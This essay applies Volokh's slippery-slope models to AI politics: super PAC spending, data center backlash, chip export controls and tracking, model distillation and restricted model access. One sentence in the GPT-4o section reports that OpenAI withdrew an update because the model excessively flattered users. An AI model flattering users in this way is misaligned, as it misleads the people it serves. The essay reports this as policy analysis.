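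### Real strength and apparent strength

Political momentum depends on what legislators believe about a movement's strength. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Volokh imagines that just before such a vote, 210 representatives supported handgun registration and 225 opposed it, some of them out of fear of the association. The defeat doesn't reduce the association's membership, but if it convinces eight of those opponents that the association is weaker than they thought and they change sides, registration has the 218 votes it needs.

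Lobbyists can make themselves look stronger than they are. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A legislator who knew only the overall success rate of 92% would overestimate the danger of opposing Fairshake.

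White argues that committees like Fairshake get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out, but he won. The industry can still spend as much on the next election, but its threats may now frighten lawmakers less. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) that AI donors had modelled their own campaign on crypto's 2024 success.

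### When programmes create defenders

Political scientists study the political-power slope as part of "policy feedback", or how a policy shapes later politics. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguished policies that give people resources and reasons to organise from those through which people learn about government.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) is the best-known study of a policy that created a constituency for itself. Campbell used surveys and historical records to argue that Social Security helped turn older Americans into the country's most politically active age group. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who depend on the programme most. Poorer people usually take less part in politics, so rising wealth among older people does not easily explain this pattern.

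A 2008 lottery in Oregon gives better evidence of cause and effect. The state had too few places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, so it drew names. In *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein (2019) used the draw to estimate that coverage raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7%. They found no increase in later elections, up to the 2010 midterms. A valuable benefit may therefore raise turnout only briefly, and turnout alone doesn't show that people voted to expand the programme.

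Other programmes have failed to create defenders. For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), Joe Soss interviewed people who received either disability insurance or cash welfare. Welfare recipients often felt at the mercy of their caseworkers, concluded that complaining was pointless and came to expect the same of government in general. In 1988 Congress gave older Americans more protection against large medical bills and charged the better-off among them a new tax to pay for it. Many already had similar insurance and protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

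People may also fail to notice that a policy helps them. Suzanne Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) reports a survey in which 60% of people who claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be even less likely to connect it with a regulator's decision not to restrict it.

The closest parallel to data centers is wind power in Ontario. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes found that the governing party lost between 4 and 10% of the vote near wind turbines, although climate policy was generally popular. The burdens fell on people living nearby, who knew whom to blame, while the benefits were spread thinly over everyone.

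### Industry money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI and a single national standard, resembles the lobby in Volokh's marijuana example. It reported $50.8 million in donations in its January 2026 filings with the Federal Election Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network itself put its total at $125 million, including affiliated nonprofit groups, NOTUS reported. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the largest donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million between them.

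But the growth of AI has also enriched people who want stricter rules. Public First, a rival network, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Unlike the marijuana companies in Volokh's example, which all want to advertise, AI companies disagree about what the next step should be.

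Leading the Future began well, with 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed winning their primaries and two still to face a vote, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Three early winners were running in safely Republican seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), so their victories are weak evidence of the group's strength in November.

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the money defeated Bores, it did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also reports that the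 industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

The table shows seven races that went on to the November election, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), partly from a pro-data-center super PAC | | Graham lost |
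| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
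| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. Party seems to have mattered more than AI money, since six of the seven Republicans lost in a good year for Democrats. In South Carolina the money may even have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, made it a campaign issue and called Graham "Data Center Darline".

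AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The donors may still gain from grateful winners in safe seats, but that would show in later votes in Congress, not in election results.

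### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

AI users can win concessions from a company without a vote. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because the model flattered users excessively. Many users protested the removal online, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

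OpenAI's release of GPT-4o created the group that later defended it, much as a voucher programme creates a group of parents who defend it. But these users wanted to keep GPT-4o rather than move to the newer model that was supposed to replace it. People who depend on A can therefore hinder B when B takes A away.

The protesters' influence also depended on their numbers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The first protest clearly changed OpenAI's decision, because the company reversed it almost at once, but that protest did not lead to wider access or greater autonomy for AI.

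### Workers and creators

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows how AI can create organised opposition before it has replaced many people. The Writers Guild of America asked for limits on AI, and the studios at first offered only annual meetings to discuss technology. After a 148-day strike, the studios agreed that AI-generated text would not count as a writer's work and that they could not force writers to use AI. The change from the first offer is good evidence that the union's pressure mattered, though the strike was also about pay and staffing.

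Creators also helped defeat a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, turned against the proposal, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Large technology companies had lobbied for it. State officials and children's advocates also opposed it, so the defeat was not due to musicians alone.

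The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, had less success in California. They persuaded legislators to pass bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The union might have done better if the legislature alone had decided.

### Builders and neighbours

Other unions are among AI's strongest supporters. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that construction workers have found jobs building a huge number of data centers and that their union leaders say membership is growing faster than ever. The unions lobby Congress and state legislatures, and their members attend town meetings to answer complaints about planned projects.

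Construction workers have a reason to want B, because their jobs end when A is finished. Virginia's legislative auditor, in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), estimated that a typical data center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. The builders then need another project, perhaps in another town. The neighbours still live beside the data center, but the town may have few residents whose jobs depend on it.

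Tax revenue can give a whole town a reason to support a data center. The Virginia auditor found that the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data centers. President Trump said in August that a mayor or governor should want a data center for the jobs and taxes. But revenue doesn't always lead to more approvals. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended automatic approval for new ones in 2025.

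States also often give up some of the revenue to attract the industry. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, at a projected cost of close to $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). On Volokh's theory, the companies that benefit should be able to defend such a subsidy. Yet Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, promised before the election to end the exemption, and James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, also campaigned against it.

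Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in ten states on November 3. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

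The places that voted on data centers were not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so many were in towns that already had organised opponents. But an NBC News exit poll, also cited by Stanciuc, found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community. This suggests the industry would have lost in many other towns too.

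The effect on elections to Congress is less certain. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then as AI "boosters". That would suggest an effect only if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who won, but Republicans in general tended to favour data centers.

### Which side is growing faster

For data centers, the opposition has almost certainly grown faster. Few people had heard of them two years earlier, according to Levy. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. By May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed having one in their community. The two polls used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 bills on data centers in 2026, almost twice as many as the year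 before, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

Much of this opposition results from A itself, because people are objecting to buildings that already exist or that companies have proposed. As with the thermostat, a larger supply may reduce the demand for more. The opposition has also changed policy. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, and Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them in September. Both acted before the elections, so they recognized the political danger without first losing office.

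A voter can use a chatbot at work and still oppose a data center next door, so opposition to data centers need not mean opposition to AI. Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress show the parties far apart on data centers but close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. No comparable series of votes shows whether AI software is gaining supporters or opponents faster. Most users have little reason to lobby unless someone threatens to take the software away, whereas workers who fear for their jobs already have unions.

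Opponents' victories may move more data centers than they stop. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned US capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers, according to Stanciuc. Developers can move some of those projects to places that still want the jobs and revenue. If residents near the new sites react as people did in Ohio, each move will create more opponents, but the data center may already be built by then.

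## Do evaded rules and unequal access push policy further?

Like the street-camera example, three more of Volokh's slippery slopes depend on people whose least favorite option is the first step (A). They may dislike it because others evade it (enforcement need), because it treats similar people differently (equality), or because its rules are hard to apply (administration cost).

### The voters who like the compromise least

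Volokh uses the same invented electorate to explain evasion and unequal treatment. In one example, marijuana is legal (0), and legislators are considering a ban with mild enforcement (A) or with intrusive searches and strict penalties (B). In the other, the state funds only public schools (0), and legislators are considering vouchers for secular private schools (A) or for all private schools, including religious ones (B). Changing the law takes 55% of the vote.

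| Group | Ranking, best to worst | View of the marijuana ban | View of school vouchers | Share | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, A, B | The fewer restrictions the better | The fewer vouchers the better | 10% | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0, B, A | A ban is unwise, but a ban people ignore is worse | Vouchers are unwise, but leaving out religious schools is worse | 20% | No | Yes | No |
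| 3 | A, 0, B | A mild ban, never a harsh one | Secular schools, never religious ones | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | A, B, 0 | A mild ban, but a harsh one beats none | Secular schools, but including all beats having no vouchers | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | B, 0, A | A harsh ban or none | Every school or none | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | B, A, 0 | The stricter the better | The more vouchers the better | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
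| | | | **Vote in favour** | | **60%** | **60%** | **50%** |

As with the cameras, B fails if it is proposed before A is in place but passes afterwards, because group 2 switches sides. Repealing B would then require the votes of groups 1, 2 and 3, who together have only 50%.

The people who dislike the compromise would accept any alternative to it, including repeal. Groups 2 and 5 would vote to go back from A to 0, but only group 1 would join them, so repeal would get 40%. B wins because far more people want as much of the policy as possible than want as little as possible. If groups 1 and 6 swapped sizes, repeal would get 60% and B only 40%. Voters would never have passed A in that case, but an agency might have introduced it without a vote.

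Group 2 has a rather particular view of marijuana. Its members think a ban is slightly unwise, but that letting people ignore a ban is very unwise because it teaches them to ignore other laws too. How many people hold this view should depend on how widespread evasion is. Suppose one voter counts a strict ban as 6 units of harm, and a mild ban as 2 units plus 10 times the share of users who ignore it. This voter would always rather have no ban. If there has to be one, the voter prefers the strict version when

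2 + 10 × share who evade > 6

which means when more than 40% of users evade the mild one. If this mechanism is at work, support for strict enforcement should grow as evasion becomes more visible, and it should grow among people who never wanted the law. Demands from people who always wanted strict enforcement are much weaker evidence.

Volokh once overlooked a slope of this kind when he wrote an article in favour of using red-light cameras to ticket drivers but not car owners. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that legislators might then start fining the owners. Volokh wouldn't mind that result, but he thought people who would mind deserved a warning.

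Unequal treatment can also lead to more restrictions. Volokh calls the resentment people feel when the law restricts speech that harms others but not speech that harms them "censorship envy." Supporters of campus speech codes, for example, have asked why the law protects businesses from copying and false advertising but does less to protect a black student from racist abuse.

### Distinctions that are too hard to apply

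The same table applies to a rule that is sensible in principle but hard to administer. Group 2 would then be people who want no rule but prefer a broad, simple rule to a narrow one that officials keep getting wrong.

Volokh gives several examples from the courts. The US Supreme Court first strongly protected religious conduct in cases about traditional practices of established groups. It later protected unusual personal beliefs too, partly because it decided that secular judges could not determine which beliefs were central to a religion. The Court once came within one vote of abolishing the free speech exception for obscenity, partly because the test was so hard to apply. A prominent Dutch doctor made a similar argument about assisted suicide. Some patients want to die to avoid burdening their families, and the doctor saw no principled way to separate that influence from religion, education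 and everything else that shapes a person's choices.

AI companies face this problem when they have to tell security researchers from criminals. Suppose that giving an applicant access to a powerful hacking model does $800 of good on average, but also $500 of harm, because a few applicants are criminals. Admitting everyone then produces a net benefit of $300 per applicant. Vetting costs $200 per applicant. If it catches every criminal and turns away nobody else, it raises the net benefit to $600. But if it catches only 30% of the criminals, the net benefit is $250, and admitting everyone is the better choice.

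If access did only $400 of good on average, perfect vetting would still yield a net benefit of $200. If only the weaker vetting were available, the company would lose $150 per applicant by using it and $100 by admitting everyone, so it should refuse everyone. Free access or a total ban can therefore replace a distinction that is hard to apply, depending on how much good access does.

### Smuggled chips and proposals to track them

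US controls on chip exports are the best place to look for an enforcement-need slope in AI policy. Since October 2022, the government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. The true number is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, but researchers have to guess how much smuggling they missed. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale creates an opportunity to divert it.

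By 2025, US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go much further by directing the Commerce Department to require some way of checking where advanced chips are after export, whoever buys them.

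One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a trusted server sends the signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because that time covers the trip in both directions. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Feldgoise and colleagues considered five kinds of check and found that only this one and physical inspections were good enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers see serious limitations in timed signals and recommend inspections as a supplement.

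Opponents question whether tracking is practical or wise. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Critics argue that attackers could exploit the tracking features, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

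Smugglers may also evade tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version would let Commerce rely on "periodic" audits, which need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random inspections. If Congress chose scheduled audits and smugglers learned to evade them, the argument for those audits would then support random inspections.

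### Whose minds did the smuggling change?

The export controls clearly helped to cause the tracking bill. If it had been legal to sell the chips to China, nobody would have needed to smuggle them there, or to propose tracking them because of smuggling. The link between A and B is firmer here than in most AI examples. But the case fits the enforcement-need slope in Volokh's table only if the smuggling also won over people who would otherwise have opposed stricter measures.

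The timing gives this idea some support. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House select committee on China called the case a "wake-up call", and the Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* repeated the phrase in support of the bill. But the bill already had backers in both parties, and the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by voice vote, which leaves no record of who had changed their mind.

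Smuggling gave many of those backers a good argument for strict controls, but they wanted such controls anyway. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, describes the Chip Security Act and two other bills as the top priorities of lawmakers in both parties who want to "starve China of AI chips" and of the equipment to make them. Such lawmakers belong in group 6.

Nvidia seems to fit group 2 better. It would presumably rather sell its chips freely, and in 2025 it lobbied to keep an earlier restriction out of the annual defence bill. Yet on November 30, 2026, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, which it presented as a way to combat smuggling (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, at a Senate hearing, its chief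 executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and asked how it could now be in favour.

Nvidia's motive was probably commercial rather than a new dislike of lawbreaking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose from strict enforcement there. It may also have hoped that voluntary tracking would protect its sales to other countries. From outside, a company's wish to avoid something worse can look just like a voter's anger at seeing a law flouted.

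The table lists the main measures of 2026 and separates those that enforce an existing limit from those that add a new one.

| Measure | What it does | Enforces or extends? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location checks or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad | Mostly enforces | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report smuggling | Enforces | Passed the Senate in May |
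| Remote-access rule | Requires a licence to supply chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Extends, though officials describe it as closing a gap | In force since November 19 |
| Licences for five more countries | Covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Extends | In force since November 19 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months | Extends | Cleared to join the defence bill |
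| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese firms | Extends | Cleared to join the defence bill |

Senator Warner's office (2026) announced the Senate's vote on rewards. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the other bills needed to join the defence bill, Faisal reports. He first signalled support for them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By then negotiators had softened the MATCH Act to let firms service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning such work outright. Scott may have been responding to the smuggling, to compromises like this one or to bargaining over the rest of the defence bill.

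The remote-access rule shows why "evasion" needs a careful definition. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center has not smuggled anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, justified the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't stay below the threshold by spreading work among them. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the government's claims about earlier rental arrangements "contestable." If those arrangements were legal, the companies were using a gap in the law, and voters who dislike lawbreaking would have no special reason to object. People who wanted the controls to keep computing power from China would object just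 as strongly whether or not the arrangements were legal.

The licences for five more countries fit the theory better, because BIS cited the risk of diversion when it imposed them. Buyers in those countries now need permission even if they have never smuggled anything. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that location checks would avoid such broad restrictions. It says that without them BIS must choose between blocking honest buyers and letting smugglers through, and that with them American companies could export more. If this is right, someone who fears ever wider licensing should support location checks. If Congress passes the bill, it will be easy to check the claim by seeing whether BIS relaxes the five-country rule.

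Policy also loosened while smuggling was at its height. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system for chips, and it later allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. Widespread evasion therefore did not push policy steadily in one direction. It gave supporters of stricter controls an effective argument, but a president who wanted more sales could ignore it for a time.

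### Copying models through their answers

Companies have also had trouble enforcing their limits on distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A House committee reported in April 2026 that US companies had tightened access after the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled their models, but that Chinese users still gained access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad (ASIS International).

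The US government's response then grew sharper. A week after the House report, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table", as would the Entity List, which bars suppliers from providing American technology to listed companies without a licence (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). On September 8, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in an advisory. It described which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not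 merely a supplement" (CyberScoop). China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

The advisory asked American developers to act at once, for example by altering their answers to suspected distillers and sharing what they knew with one another. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that lawmakers were already considering penalties. The remote-access rule followed ten weeks later, but it concerns who may rent chips, and BIS gave the evasion of chip controls as its reason. The timing alone does not show that the rule was a response to distillation.

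Just Security makes the enforcement argument that the government must act because companies' own defences have not deterred Chinese developers. But the loudest complaints came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which wrote the rules against distillation and compete with the companies they accuse. They resemble voters who wanted the rule enforced from the start. An enforcement-need slope would require people who thought the companies' rules too restrictive but came to support sanctions because so many users were breaking those rules.

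Stricter enforcement may burden ordinary customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. Distillers and busy businesses both send many questions. If AI companies cannot tell them apart, they may demand identity documents from everyone, which would add an administration-cost slope to the enforcement problem. Evasion can therefore narrow access to AI even while other pressures widen it.

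### When an opponent's AI makes yours worth more

One side's use of AI can encourage the other side to use more, even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a company takes ten days to test and install a security fix by hand. An AI agent could do it in one day without asking anyone, but it would sometimes break something, causing an average loss of 4 units per fix. The company also loses 1 unit for each day that attackers can exploit the flaw. If attackers need twelve days to work out an attack, the company loses nothing by installing the fix by hand. If AI lets them attack after three days, installing it by hand leaves the company exposed for seven days and loses it 7 units, so the agent becomes the better choice.

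This is an arms dynamic. The company's managers couldn't have avoided the pressure by refusing a first step, because the company never adopted a lesser policy that made the agent more attractive. Laws against hacking affect the calculation only if they slow attackers down. Contempt for evaded rules doesn't affect the calculation, since the company would reach the same conclusion if it cared only about its own losses.

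An arms dynamic can still form part of a slippery slope. If an AI company releases a tool that finds software flaws (A) and attackers get hold of it, defenders may start letting AI install fixes without human approval (B). A would then have led to B by helping the attackers. People who fear B would have a reason to oppose A, but only if attackers could not soon get a similar tool elsewhere.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, put defenders under this kind of pressure in October 2026. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited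 access to their sites. Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) described no mass exploitation.

AI clearly sped up the discovery of these flaws, but it can do that without being given more autonomy. Limiting access to a website is an old precaution that requires no AI. The Booz Allen analyst who reviewed software with Mythos worked faster but, as far as the firm's description shows, still decided what to fix. Defenders could give AI more autonomy by letting it install fixes before anyone approves them. Researchers could look for this by asking the same organisations, before and after an emergency like the PHP one, how many of their fixes went in without a person's approval. A lasting rise would be better evidence of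 slippage than a brief exception during the emergency.

### Who gets the restricted models

When an AI company gives a powerful model to only a few organisations, the others can object that this is unfair. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos to selected partners and widened access later in 2026. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work. On an equality account, restricted access (A) led to wider access (B) because leaving people out seemed unfair.

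The order of these releases is not enough to support that account. People can ask for access because they need it, because they think it is unfair to exclude them, or because a competitor has it. A hospital that runs the same vulnerable software as one of Anthropic's partners has a strong claim based on need, and it would want the model even if nobody else had it.

One way to separate need from fairness is to ask whether the excluded party would be satisfied if everyone else lost access too. Someone with Volokh's multi-peaked preferences would be at least partly satisfied, because nobody would have an unfair advantage any more. The hospital would gain almost nothing. When Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, all customers lost access, but that didn't make a hospital's software safer.

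Rivalry is harder to distinguish from fairness, because a security firm whose competitors have Mythos would also be pleased to see them lose it. The two motives are easier to tell apart after the firm gets access itself, when a firm that cared about fairness should still want Anthropic to admit those left outside, while one that cared only about its competitors would probably be happy for Anthropic to admit nobody else.

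Anthropic's stated reason has more to do with need than with equal treatment. It titled its August announcement *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and the access it granted later also depended partly on need. The tiers in its October programme for vetted security professionals replaced one unequal arrangement with another, more generous one. A company that felt bound to treat everyone alike would have had trouble defending those tiers.

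Anthropic also had commercial reasons to widen access, since security firms that can't use Mythos may turn to OpenAI. Better safeguards might also have made a wider release acceptable, even if nobody had complained. To identify an equality slope, researchers would need to know which groups Anthropic turned away in April, what they asked for, and whether Anthropic changed its plans in response. The evidence would be especially strong if Anthropic had admitted a group with little need for the model on the grounds that a similar group already had it.

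### Unequal treatment between countries

Countries have made the clearest complaints about unequal access. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. American partners, allies and the industry protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

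If unequal treatment brought the rule down, it pushed policy back towards 0. Volokh's model allows this, because people who hate an unequal compromise will accept repeal as readily as extension. An agency had introduced the tiers without a vote, so they never needed majority support. But a new administration was also elected before the rule was abandoned, and it might have dropped the tiers even without protests. The industry objected at least partly because it would lose sales, and a worldwide rule that treated every country equally badly would have reduced sales further.

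BIS has since created a smaller inequality. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the five countries it considers likely smuggling routes, but generally exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. So a Malaysian company may need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. A Malaysian company that asks for the same exemption could be motivated by fairness, profit or both. If it argued instead that the American company should need a licence too, that preference could help push the restriction further.

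The MATCH Act raises a similar question about the companies that make chipmaking machines. It would give US partners 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. An American manufacturer that cannot sell to China may call it unfair that a Dutch or Japanese rival can, but it would also profit from that rival's exclusion. Legislators can want common rules without caring about fairness or the manufacturer's profit, because controls on American machines achieve little if China can buy equivalent ones elsewhere.

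Commercial reasons also motivated the decision to sell H200 chips to China. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the apparent long-term goal was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs, but China kept trying to build its own supply. The policy's supporters never had to argue that China deserved the same access as other countries.

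## Do early court rulings on AI extend to later cases?

Judges who dislike an unequal rule can extend it, just as voters can. But judges, unlike voters, may also move from A to B because the law obliges them to follow an earlier ruling. Even when it doesn't, they are trained to treat past rulings as a guide.

### Four routes from one ruling to the next

In a legal-effect slope, A changes how existing law applies to B, so B can follow even if nobody has changed their mind about either. Binding precedent is the clearest example. In the US federal system, a precedential ruling by an appeals court binds the trial courts in its region and later panels of the same court, while a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Even a binding ruling controls only later cases that are similar in the facts that mattered to the decision.

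Concern for equal treatment can lead a judge to extend decision A even when it isn't binding precedent. A judge who thinks A was a mistake may still find it worse to give one litigant a benefit and refuse it to another in much the same position.

Judges may also find an earlier ruling convincing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out that precedents are supposed to be carefully reasoned and come from people with high status. Suppose the Supreme Court lets governments punish only racially, sexually and religiously bigoted insults, because they have little value as speech. Later justices may agree that insults have little value but see no reason to single out the bigoted ones. They would then extend the exception to all insults. This danger may explain why the Court has sometimes refused to create an exception.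 It declined to remove protection from profanity because the principle for doing so seemed "inherently boundless".

The right to contraception expanded in a similar way. Volokh recounts that at the oral argument in 1965, Justice Byron White suggested abortion was "a rather different problem from contraception". The Court later relied on the contraception ruling to protect abortion too, and White dissented.

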